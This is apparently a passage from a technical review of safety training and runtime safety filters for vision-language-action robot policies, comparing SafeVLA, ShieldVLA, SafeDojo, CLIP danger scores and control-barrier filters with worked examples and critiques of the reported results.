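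They also compared the robots in extreme cases, where the task is impossible or very hard. FLaRe's average cost there was 71.68 and SafeVLA's was 2.20, about 33 times lower. In one video, a baseline robot drives into a harpoon pointing towards it and tries to turn while still touching it. In another, the robot wedged in the hallway keeps hitting the furniture and the walls. Much of FLaRe's cost probably comes from repeated collisions, because a trapped robot can keep hitting things until its 600 steps run out. SafeVLA can greatly lower its cost just by backing off or by ending the attempt, which is one of its 20 actions.

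The cost in all of these results counts violations without weighing how serious they are. Scraping along a door frame for ten steps can add ten times as much cost as touching a handsaw once, and a single accident that would put someone in hospital could have a cost of 1. A high cost in this benchmark mostly means that something went wrong for a long time, so the project page's claim that SafeVLA eliminates catastrophic high-cost events doesn't show that it prevents the most serious accidents.

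### New colours and new light

The researchers tested SafeVLA under distribution shift by altering the appearance of the simulated houses. They changed the brightness and colour of the lights, the colours of walls, floors and doors, or the materials of furniture and other objects, and in a fourth test they made all three changes together.

Success fell by 6 points at most. Costs changed more. In the object-finding task, the average cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2. For fetching, it stayed between 8 and 9 with new light or new materials, but rose to 15.3 with new colours and 12.5 with all the changes at once. Picking up remained below 2 throughout. (The undisturbed cost of fetching is 9.0 in this comparison and 8.1 in the main one. Using the higher figure would reduce the headline improvement from about 84 to 82 per cent.)

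Zhang and colleagues describe the safety gains as maintained, and even the worst of these costs is well below FLaRe's in the undisturbed houses. But the limit probably didn't hold. If FLaRe's cost at the end of training was close to its test cost, the limits were about 2.5 for finding an object and 8.7 for fetching one, and SafeVLA exceeded both with new colours. Its average of 15.3 also means that some fetching episodes cost more than 10, a level no plotted episode had reached. The Lagrangian method constrains only the average cost over the training scenes, so exceeding the limit in a house with differently coloured walls isn't a fault in the method.

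All four changes affect only what the scene looks like. None of them introduces a hazard new to the robot, a different arm, or a child who walks into the room. The robot's fifth hazard, dangerous equipment, shows why new hazards are a harder test. A robot can learn to avoid handsaws and gas canisters individually without learning to avoid other dangerous equipment, such as a deep fryer. Testing it with a recoloured handsaw doesn't show whether it has learned to avoid dangerous equipment in general.

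All of these results come from simulation. The researchers call their reliance on simulation for both training and evaluation a primary limitation, and say extensive testing on physical robots is a necessary next step. Earlier studies with SPOC and FLaRe moved from simulation to the real world with some success, so transfer is plausible, but those studies were about completing tasks. Whether cautious behavior transfers may depend on details that simulators get wrong, such as how easily a stack of plates slides.

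Training directly on real robots would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because the robot would have to commit many safety violations for the method to learn from. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises this family of methods for needing too many trials and exploring unsafely. It uses a video model to predict the outcomes and safety costs of the robot's actions, so that some of the accidents happen only in the predicted video. The model then has to predict accidents correctly, even though they are rare in recorded robot data.

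### What an average cost permits

A robot that incurs a cost of exactly 3 in every episode meets a limit of 3. A robot that has 99 harmless episodes followed by one with a cost of 300 also meets it, since 300 divided by 100 is 3. The two have the same $J_c$, so they produce the same update to $\lambda$. If they also succeed equally often, they get the same score, and training doesn't favor the first. A family using the second robot once a day would have a disastrous episode about every hundred days.

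Zhang and colleagues first write the problem so that every episode must have zero cost, then replace this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't solve the strict version directly. A network can meet an average limit even if a few episodes have very high costs. SafeVLA's distribution of costs suggests that this didn't happen in the houses where they tested it, but another network could satisfy the same limit and have a much longer tail of high-cost episodes.

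The average also runs over scenes, so safe behavior in some scenes can offset unsafe behavior in others. Suppose a robot trains in 100 kitchens, and one has a passage so narrow that the only quick route brushes past the stove. The robot can stay within the limit by committing no safety violations in the other 99 kitchens and taking the quick route in this one. The family who live there would still be exposed to the danger, even though the average meets the limit.

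Giving serious harm a higher cost would help with some of this, and the researchers plan to add such weights. If touching a person with a hot pan cost 1,000, a robot with a limit of 3 could do it in at most three episodes out of a thousand. But someone would have to decide how many broken vases are as bad as one burn. The CMDP takes both that number and the limit as given, so the disagreements about values that planners face would recur as disagreements about weights.

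The limit also doesn't apply once the robot is in use. The multiplier is used only in training, and the finished network outputs its most probable actions without checking whether they are safe. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit way to enforce boundaries when the robot acts. "Soft" is a little unfair to the Lagrangian method during training, since the multiplier keeps rising while the average cost exceeds the limit, but it is accurate for a robot in use. The SafeVLA researchers themselves expect that real robots will also need physical barriers or filters.

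To close the loophole in the average, the researchers suggest limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, but they leave this to future work. Measured over the worst 5 per cent, the steady robot has a CVaR of 3 and the robot with one disaster in a hundred episodes has a CVaR of $300/5=60$, so a limit of 10 would accept the first and reject the second. The same limit would still accept a robot with one disaster in a thousand episodes, because its worst 50 episodes would average only 6. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates which states are still safe to act from instead of trading off reward against average cost, and claims 57 per cent lower costs than SafeVLA.

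## Can training prevent the violations that an average cost limit permits?

A robot can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause a rare disaster. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, is stricter because it judges a robot only by its worst moment. *ShieldVLA* applies this idea to training VLAs. *SafeDojo* keeps a limit on average cost but concentrates on the riskiest steps of each run, and has the robot practise in predicted video.

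### Judging a path by its worst moment

Reachability uses the same kind of signed margin as a safety cost, written $\ell(s)$ for state $s$. Suppose the margins between the pan and the child on three successive steps are 5, 3 and −1 centimetres. The average is about +2.3 centimetres, which looks safe even though the pan came a centimetre too close on the third step. Reachability scores the path by its smallest margin, −1, so larger margins before or afterwards can't raise the score.

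The value of a state is the worst margin on the best path the robot could still take from it:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

If the value is zero or more, the robot can stay safe from then on. If it is negative, a violation will follow whatever the robot does, even if none has happened yet. For example, suppose the robot is moving towards the child, needs 30 centimetres to stop and can't swerve. If its margin is 20 centimetres, its present position is harmless, but the value is −10.

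A robot can learn these values from experience by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the worst margin it will meet if it takes action $a$ now and then acts as safely as possible. The safety Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}$ updates the estimate for one step using the estimate for the next:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the present reward to the future ones. This operator instead takes the smaller of the present margin and the best value that can follow, so one bad step lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. The discount mixes in a little of the present margin. It also makes repeated updates converge on a single answer, because each update shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates to at most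 $\gamma$ times its previous size.

With the same three margins and $\gamma=0.99$, and assuming the robot has no better path, the last step has a value of −1. The step before it has a value of $0.01\times 3+0.99\times(-1)=-0.96$, and the first has a value of $0.01\times 5+0.99\times(-0.96)\approx-0.90$. This negative value marks the first step as unsafe while the pan is still 5 centimetres clear.

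### Separating progress from recovery

ShieldVLA trains a separate network, the safety critic, to estimate $Q$ from a camera image and a proposed action. The critic learns from a stored record of the robot's attempts, so it can reuse rare dangerous moments many times. During training, it also decides what the VLA learns from each step:

$$L=\begin{cases}L_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a)>\delta\\[2pt] -\beta\,Q(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

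Here $o$ is the camera image, $\bar a$ is the VLA's average action for that image, and $\delta$ is a small threshold that allows for errors in the critic. The term $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual loss for improving task success.

When the critic rates the action as feasible, the VLA learns only to complete the task. Otherwise, it learns only to choose an action with a higher safety value. The robot carrying the pan to the table would learn to move quickly and directly while the child was well clear, and to turn away or stop when its next action would bring the pan too close to the child.

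The Lagrangian method, by contrast, lets reward and cost compete throughout training. ShieldVLA argues that this makes robots cautious even where there is no danger. Its own method still uses the average cost per episode to adjust $\beta$, which rises when that average exceeds a budget and falls when it doesn't. But $\beta$ affects only the steps that the critic has flagged.

ShieldVLA uses the critic and the gate only in training so, as with SafeVLA, nothing checks the robot's actions afterwards.

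### Danger scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a margin for every image it learns from. A simulator can measure distances exactly, but a home robot's camera can't, and paying people to label every frame would be expensive. The researchers therefore have a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, score each frame against rubrics, which are short questions about one kind of danger.

For a small wheeled robot, the rubrics cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, whether part of the obstacle is hidden, and how little room there is to get round it. The model scores each from 0 to 1, and the prompt describes several points on each scale, so that 1 for closeness means "about to touch". The researchers weighted the five scores by 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 give a weighted total of $\rho=3+2.4+1.5+0+0.9=7.8$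 out of a possible 19.

That total has no natural zero, so a calibration step converts it into a margin. The researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts from $\rho$ whether a frame belongs to an unsafe episode:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\rho)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}},\qquad \hat\ell=-(a\rho+b)$$

With illustrative values of $a=0.5$ and $b=-4$, the frame above has a margin of $\hat\ell=0.1$ and is just on the safe side.

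This removes the need for frame-by-frame labels, but each practice episode still needs a label of safe or unsafe, which the simulator provided in these experiments. Every frame inherits its episode's label, so a picture of an empty corridor counts as unsafe if the robot later hits a chair.

To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers also collected pairs in which the scorer had rated a safe frame as more dangerous than an unsafe one. They then used a larger model to generate a question that would tell the two frames apart. For the wheeled robot, the result covered how close the robot is to the obstacle's edge and how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's position. For a household robot, the model generated similar questions about blocked paths and nearby obstacles.

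### Five simulated tests

The researchers compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. In Dubins-VL, a simple car moves at constant speed past round obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball with a cylinder in the way. In Franka-Reach, an arm reaches past an upright cylinder. The other two are household tasks from Safety-CHORES. The table gives the rate of safe successes and the average cost over 200 episodes.

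| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Franka-Reach | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

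The researchers report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The table supports the success rate figure, but its cost reductions range from 21 to 74 per cent and average about 47 per cent. The average reaches 57 per cent only if the cost on Dubins-VL was zero, as the paper's text states, but the paper's results contradict this.

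Most of the improvements are large compared with the variation among three training runs of ShieldVLA. Navigation cost is an exception, since the gap of 0.38 isn't much bigger than the standard deviation of 0.23. Another method, VisionCBF, had an even lower cost in that environment, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24 per cent of episodes.

The stricter definition of success also shows how often successful episodes can include violations under an average limit. In its original tests, SafeVLA fetched the object 63.7 per cent of the time, but these successes could include violations. Under the stricter definition, it succeeded in 34 per cent of episodes. If the two tests are comparable, nearly half of its original successes included at least one violation.

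ShieldVLA improves on this but doesn't eliminate violations. Its average cost is above zero in all five environments, and between 32 and 55 per cent of episodes in the four robot environments weren't safe successes. The researchers don't report how many of those episodes involved a violation rather than a harmless failure. They also don't report the cost of the worst episodes, an important omission for a method designed to improve on average cost limits.

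### What the gate and the scores contribute

To test the gate, the researchers replaced it on TurtleBot-Nav with a penalty from the same critic, applied in every state. Success fell from 54 to 33 per cent and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. They attribute ShieldVLA's advantage to the gate, but that seems right only for success. The penalty version still reduced cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 to 7.8, almost nine-tenths of the total reduction, so most of the safety gain in this environment came from the critic and the scores that trained it.

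In another comparison, the researchers replaced the rubric margin with a plain collision signal, +1 for a safe frame and −5 for a collision. Success fell by at least 20 points on both TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, but cost also fell, from 6.9 to 2.8 on the first and from 3.5 to 1.2 on the second. The researchers say that a signal without gradations makes the gate act too early. That doesn't explain the result for fetching, where success rose from 49 to 60 per cent and cost rose from 5.5 to 7.1. A developer who cared only about avoiding violations would have preferred the plain collision signal in two of the four environments.

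The threshold $\delta$ can matter even more. On Dubins-VL, raising it from 0 to 0.15 reduced the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success fell only from 42 to 41 per cent. The researchers set $\delta$ separately for each environment and would have to tune it again for a physical robot.

ShieldVLA and SafeVLA were also tested in three environments with colours and lighting changed after training. ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA under every condition. With both changes at once, ShieldVLA's cost on TurtleBot-Nav rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.4 to 0.8 and its success rate stayed at about 70 per cent, so the robot hadn't just stopped moving.

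The experiments don't show why this happens. The researchers say the critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar, so the gate switches to recovery sooner, but that can't explain these results because the VLA was running without the gate, with fixed weights. Training with the gate may have produced behaviour that depends less on colour and light. As in SafeVLA's own tests, none of the changes introduced a new hazard.

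### How a learned critic loses the guarantee

Reachability is attractive because it can provide a proof that the robot can stay safe from any state whose true value is zero or more. However, the proof that the updates converge assumes a table with an exact entry for every state and action. ShieldVLA instead uses a neural network trained on limited data, and the paper describes its safety claims as "empirical rather than formal".

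The rubrics are another source of error. The critic learns which states the scorer rates as safe, and the scorer can be wrong. Only Dubins-VL allows a direct check, because the researchers also trained a critic there on true distances. That critic did slightly better, with 38 per cent success and a cost of 1.1, compared with 32 per cent and 1.3 for the rubrics. But Dubins-VL shows a few round obstacles from above, and that is much easier to judge than an image of a kitchen.

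As with a cost limit, the critic can't learn about hazards the robot never encounters during training, and the rarest accidents may be the ones a family most wants to prevent.

The operator itself also reintroduces averaging, because it takes the expected value over possible next states. Suppose the child stands still 99 times in 100, leaving a value of +2, and runs into the robot's path once in 100, with a value of −100. The expected value is $0.99\times 2-0.01\times 100=0.98$. The critic would classify the action as feasible, even though it would lead to disaster about once in 100 attempts. A worst-case analysis would reject the action, but only if it included the possibility of the child running.

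Discounting can also make the critic miss violations. Suppose the margin stays at 5 centimetres for some time before an unavoidable violation of 1 centimetre. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value $k$ steps before the violation is $5-6\times 0.99^k$, which is positive when the violation is 19 or more steps away. The arm in Franka-Reach acts 50 times a second, so at that rate the critic would miss a violation only 0.38 seconds away. Raising $\delta$ lets the critic detect violations earlier, but it also flags more harmless actions.

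Even a perfect critic wouldn't guarantee a safe robot, because the critic only affects how the VLA's weights change during training. The VLA can still output an unsafe action in a kitchen that wasn't in its training data.

### Do the danger scores detect danger?

The quality of the rubric scores matters because they replace measurements that a home robot wouldn't have. One measure of quality is how often a dangerous frame receives a worse score than a safe one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's scorer achieved 54.8 per cent. This may understate its ability, because the labels came from whole episodes and many frames marked as dangerous would have looked harmless. On 160 TurtleBot frames for which the researchers knew the true distances, the scorer achieved 51.2 per cent with the original five rubrics and 60.8 per cent after they added two more.

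A smaller version of the scorer with 2 billion parameters did worse. It tended to give every rubric the same answer, and its figure was 50 to 55 per cent, depending on the rubrics. Yet the robot trained on its scores performed almost the same, with 56 per cent success and a cost of 7.6, compared with 54 per cent and 6.9 for the robot trained on the larger model's scores. This makes it doubtful that recognising danger in individual frames explains most of ShieldVLA's improvement.

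In the prompt for the household tasks, the researchers told the model that the simulator had detected a collision or safety violation and asked how severe it was. If they used this wording for every frame, the statement was usually false. If they used it only after real violations, the simulator was supplying the information that the scorer was meant to provide.

Two studies by the same pair of researchers test a simpler kind of visual safety score. Both use CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a caption, to train simulated vehicles rather than VLAs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* gave the vehicle a bonus when the view matched captions about driving safely. It also used the average score for danger captions in each round of training to adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

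With the CLIP scores, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest of three driving settings. It rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest and didn't change detectably in the middle one. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from driving less, since 28.6 per cent of episodes there had no cost but a low return, compared with 5.2 per cent without the scores.

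The danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier because it never contributed more than 0.005 to the update, while the gap between the cost and its limit was typically about 15. Giving the score more weight would not have provided an early warning, even with a perfect detector, because averaging over 20,000 steps removes the information about when the danger appeared. In a separate racing simulator, the danger score didn't rise during the 40 steps before a collision and was usually lower then than at other times.

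*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) investigated what the score was measuring. Tetteh and Fleming applied CLIP to recordings of racing policies that had never received CLIP's scores, so the scores couldn't have influenced the driving. The recordings contained 180 episodes and 130 separate collisions. CLIP's confidence, which is based on the difference between its safe and danger scores, began to fall about 20 steps before contact.

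The fall may not be anticipation, although it looks like it, because it was larger when the nearest barrier was far away. It averaged 1.37 standard deviations in those cases and 0.34 when a barrier was close, and the smaller fall could have been chance. When the captions were rewritten, scores fell by 0.53 standard deviations for statements that the car was driving safely and by 0.51 for their negations. Scores also appeared to fall for absurd captions, such as "the racecar is made of cheese", but rose for unrelated ones, such as a description of a bowl of fruit.

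Tetteh and Fleming conclude that CLIP was mainly measuring how much the picture resembled a racing car on a track. A car that has turned off course no longer fits that description, and it is also more likely to crash. The signal also depended on the camera view, appearing only from the driver's view in the racing simulator and only from overhead in another simulator.

They then trained new driving policies with the confidence score, with a constant in its place, or with scores replayed from a different episode. The rate of very high-cost episodes was 28.1 per cent without any CLIP bonus, 19.2 per cent with the real confidence score, 17.6 per cent with the constant and 21.0 per cent with the replayed scores. The last three rates are too close to rank. But because the rate also fell with the constant, a lower rate isn't evidence that the confidence score detects hazards.

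The gain may still depend on information from the current image, though they suggest this result shows otherwise. In the earlier study, the confidence score is multiplied by a second CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches safe driving. If the bonus has the same form here, the second score can still vary from frame to frame when the confidence score is held constant.

These findings apply only partly to ShieldVLA's rubrics. The objection to averaging doesn't apply, because the critic receives a margin for each frame. The evidence about captions doesn't transfer directly, because Qwen3-VL answers specific questions, while CLIP compares a whole image with a sentence. When Tetteh and Fleming asked an older model from the same family, Qwen2-VL-7B, whether each caption was true, its danger score did rise before contact. The rise was statistically clear in 72 per cent of repeated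 comparisons with the eight captions and 51 per cent with two shorter labels. They limit their conclusions to the systems they tested.

Their experimental method does apply to ShieldVLA, because a robot can become safer even if the scorer doesn't recognise danger. A constant score would be a poor control, since it would keep the gate in one mode. Replaying rubric scores from other episodes would be a better control. If the robot became just as safe with those scores, the improvement would not depend on the scores matching the current scene.

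### Practising in predicted video

*SafeDojo* uses a specially trained collision predictor rather than a general model's judgement. For each of four sets of tabletop tasks, the researchers collected 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. They used these runs to adapt the video generator Wan 2.2 to predict the next eight frames from recent frames and eight proposed robot actions. The VLA responds to the predicted frames with eight more actions, and the process repeats.

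Two other networks evaluate each predicted run. One estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding. The other, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. It uses the video model's internal summary of the scene so far and the proposed actions, but not the frames predicted for those actions. In a test on one task, adding those frames raised safe success from 48 to 50 per cent but lowered overall success from 60 to 58 per cent. The researchers think errors in the predicted frames may have cancelled their benefit. The video therefore seems to help mainly by extending the practice to later moments, where the robot faces new decisions.

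The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so it reflects the worst moments more closely than an average over the whole run would. If a run of 160 steps includes 16 steps of certain contact and no risk at any other step, its ordinary average is 0.1, but its cost here is 1. However, a short, hard knock could still pass, because three steps of certain contact with no risk at any other step would give a cost of only $3/16\approx 0.19$, which is below the limit of 0.2.

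For each starting scene, the VLA proposes 16 runs. Training makes the actions in run $i$ more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $r_i$ and $c_i$ are the run's predicted reward and cost, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their averages and standard deviations across the 16 runs. The multiplier $\eta$ adjusts as in the Lagrangian method, using the group's average cost.

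The researchers compared SafeDojo with six alternatives on SafeLIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks with an obstacle. At Level I, the obstacle is near the object the robot has to pick up. At Level II, it is further away but in the robot's path, and none of the methods had been trained on that arrangement. The researchers also tested five tasks on physical robots, using a box as the obstacle and making ten attempts per task. The table shows how often each method completed the task without touching the obstacle.

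| Method | Level I | Level II | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitating collision-free demonstrations | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| AEGIS, a runtime filter | 28.5% | 30.5% | 16% |
| PPO, rewarded for success only | 39.9% | 43.3% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| WMPO, predicted video without a safety cost | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| WoVR, predicted video without a safety cost | 37.6% | 44.0% | 22% |
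| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

(This AEGIS is unrelated to Singh's training method of the same name.) SafeDojo leads SafeVLA by 8.25 points at Level I but by almost nothing at Level II. The percentages suggest 50 attempts at each of 16 tasks, which would make the Level II difference one attempt out of 800.

SafeDojo's advantage in simulation comes mostly from completing more tasks. About 17 per cent of its successes at Level I involved a collision, the same proportion as for SafeVLA. Across all episodes, including failures, SafeDojo avoided collisions 73 per cent of the time and SafeVLA 71 per cent. At Level II, SafeVLA avoided them slightly more often, at 76 per cent compared with 74. At Level I, the runtime filter avoided collisions most often, in about 82 per cent of episodes, but completed only a third of the tasks.

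The collisions did become shorter. SafeDojo's robot spent an average of 10.6 steps per episode touching the obstacle at Level I, compared with 16.1 for SafeVLA. One might expect this from a cost that responds more to long contact than to a brief knock.

The results on physical robots are more impressive. SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 attempts safely, compared with 18 for SafeVLA, and the researchers trained SafeDojo without any recordings of collisions on physical robots. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The obstacle was always a box, so these tests don't show whether the robot would avoid a moving hand.

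The safety head appears to be much more accurate than ShieldVLA's rubric scores. In simulated test cases not used in training, it rated a dangerous step as riskier than a safe one in 91 to 97 per cent of comparisons. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that a predictor trained on 750 collisions would recognise similar ones well. Its training labels record only whether the robot touched the obstacle, so they don't distinguish a light touch from a violent one or a cardboard box from a child. ShieldVLA is easier to extend to new hazards, because a developer could write a rubric about hot liquid, for example, in a few minutes.

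SafeDojo also needed a carefully chosen starting value for the multiplier $\eta$. On one task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38, 58 and 26 per cent respectively. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the automatic adjustment to correct a poor starting value. The researchers then used 0.2 throughout, so they chose it partly on a task that also appears in their results.

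By the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, but the robot still touched an obstacle in about 27 per cent of Level I episodes. The researchers acknowledge that keeping the predicted cost within its limit doesn't show that real collisions stay within a limit, and they recommend combining SafeDojo with monitoring and human oversight while the robot is in use.

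## What can a mathematical safety filter guarantee?

SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo all produce a trained network whose commands go to the motors unchecked. One remedy would be to verify the network itself, by proving that no picture of a kitchen with a child in it could make the VLA bring the pan too close to the child. I found no formal verification of a whole VLA in a brief search, though one may exist.

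*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains part of why controllers that use camera images are hard to verify. Verification tools work for controllers whose input is a few numbers, such as position and velocity. They start from a set of possible states, calculate every action the controller could output, work out every state that could follow, and repeat. If the input is a camera image, the tool also needs a formula for the image the camera would take in each state, and nobody has one for a complex scene. The paper's solution is to train a second network to generate the images. The proof then applies to a real robot only as far as the generated images match real ones.

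Most researchers therefore leave the network alone and put limits on its actions. A VLA's command is typically about seven numbers: three for the gripper's velocity, three for its rotation, and one to open or close it. A safety filter can check those numbers against a geometric model of the scene and correct them. The proof is then about the filter, so it covers any command the VLA might propose, including a bad one on a task the robot has never practised.

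### Why the margin never runs out

Most of these filters use a control barrier function, $B$, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the pan, $B$ could be its distance from the child minus the smallest distance allowed. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, give the rule for a robot that acts in separate steps:

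$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(s_t), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of the remaining margin that the robot may use in one step. Suppose the pan has 5 centimetres of margin left and $\gamma=0.2$. The next step must leave at least $0.8\times 5=4$ centimetres. If the VLA outputs a 3-centimetre move towards the child, which would leave 2, the filter cuts the move to 1 centimetre. The step after that may use at most 0.8 centimetres and the next 0.64, so the pan slows down as it gets closer.

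The proof that the robot stays safe consists of applying the rule repeatedly. After two steps,

$$B(s_2)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,B(s_1)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)^2\,B(s_0)$$

and after $t$ steps, $B(s_t)\ge(1-\gamma)^t B(s_0)$. Since $1-\gamma$ is never negative, the right-hand side can't be negative if the robot starts in a safe state. In the example, ten steps at the fastest permitted approach would leave $5\times 0.8^{10}\approx 0.54$ centimetres. The margin keeps shrinking but never drops below zero.

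Among the actions that satisfy the rule, the filter chooses the one closest to what the VLA proposed:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\ \lVert a-a_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad B\big(f(s_t,a)\big)\ge(1-\gamma)\,B(s_t)$$

where $f$ predicts the next state from the present state and the action. If the VLA had also proposed moving 2 centimetres sideways, parallel to the boundary of the safe region, the filter would leave that part alone.

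The proof holds only if $B$ and $f$ are correct. Suppose the robot acts 20 times a second and $f$ assumes that the child stands still. A child walking towards the pan at one metre per second covers 5 centimetres between two commands. Together with the 1 centimetre that the filter let the pan move, this turns a margin of 5 centimetres into −1 centimetre, even though the filter's calculation was correct.

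### From a camera image to a corrected command

*VLSA*, released in December 2025, builds its barrier from camera images. Its filter is also called AEGIS, the name used in the SafeDojo comparison. At the start of a task, a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". An object detector draws a box around it, and depth readings from two cameras are used to convert the pixels in the box to 3D points. The program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

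A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The program places a plane against it and calculates the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. A positive distance means the plane separates the two. The program then turns the plane to make this distance as large as possible. The largest distance equals the shortest gap between the ellipsoids and is used as the barrier value $h$. The filter enforces a continuous version of the rule, $\dot h\ge -10h$, which at 20 commands a second lets the gripper use up about half of the remaining margin per step. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

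The researchers added this filter to $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching VLA, and ran 1,600 simulated SafeLIBERO episodes. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, or to 77.9 per cent in a simpler version where the gripper couldn't rotate. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way to the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. The researchers also tried two tasks on a physical arm, but presented the results as video, without counts.

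*VLSA* includes a theorem that the gripper will not touch the obstacle if the system assesses the scene accurately, it filters the depth points precisely, and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. Collisions still occurred in nearly a third of episodes, but they don't refute the theorem, because its assumptions often failed. *VLSA* attributes the collisions to misidentified obstacles, misplaced boxes and the removal of too many points. Some also involved the rest of the arm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

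Some of these failures are predictable from the procedure. Discarding the farthest fifth of the points tends to remove a saucepan's handle, because the handle is the part farthest from the centre. The vision-language model also names only one obstacle, so a robot working between a child and a kettle has a barrier around only one of them.

### Following a hazard that moves

VLSA fits its ellipsoid only once, so if the hazard later moves, the barrier stays in the old position. Repeating the whole procedure would be slow. In tests reported in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), naming the hazard took over a second on a laptop processor, enough time for the arm to receive more than 20 commands.

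Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get some of the missing information from the VLA. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each piece of the input influences the rest of the calculation. They found a head in $\pi_{0.5}$ that gives most weight to the part of the image showing the object the robot is about to reach for. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and every other object its detector finds as an obstacle. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can do it at every step while a tracker updates the objects' positions. If no object gets clearly more weight than the others, the filter treats all of them as obstacles.

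Park and colleagues tested KNOWS only in simulation. When an obstacle moved into the robot's way, the robot collided in about 27 per cent of episodes with KNOWS, averaged over four sets of tasks, compared with 71 per cent with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start and 76 per cent with no filter. When the obstacle stayed still, the robot collided in about 27 per cent of episodes with KNOWS and 21 per cent with the fixed filter, which had the advantage of exact object outlines from the simulator.

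Park and colleagues chose the attention head using four episodes from one set of tasks, and it did worst on the longest tasks. A more serious problem is that the filter depends on the network it is supposed to check. If the VLA mistakenly reached for the child's hand, the hand would get the most attention, and the filter would stop treating it as an obstacle. Park and colleagues' data suggest that the signal is weakest when the filter is most needed, since attention to the correct object was noticeably lower in episodes that later failed. They describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

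Agarwal keeps VLSA's method for naming the hazard and fitting an ellipsoid to it, then tracks the hazard's movement with optical flow, which follows small patches of the image from frame to frame. The tracking takes about 3 milliseconds and updates the ellipsoid's position every fifth step, or four times a second. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for VLSA's filter. Task success hardly changed, from 62.9 per cent without a filter to 61.4 per cent with Agarwal's.

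A collision in these figures means the hazard moved by more than a millimetre, even if the robot didn't touch it directly. The rate of direct contact alone fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. Agarwal also ran 32 episodes on a small physical arm while a person carried the hazard across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. No other filter in this section has counts from a physical robot, so this small sample is the best available evidence that the reduction carries over to hardware.

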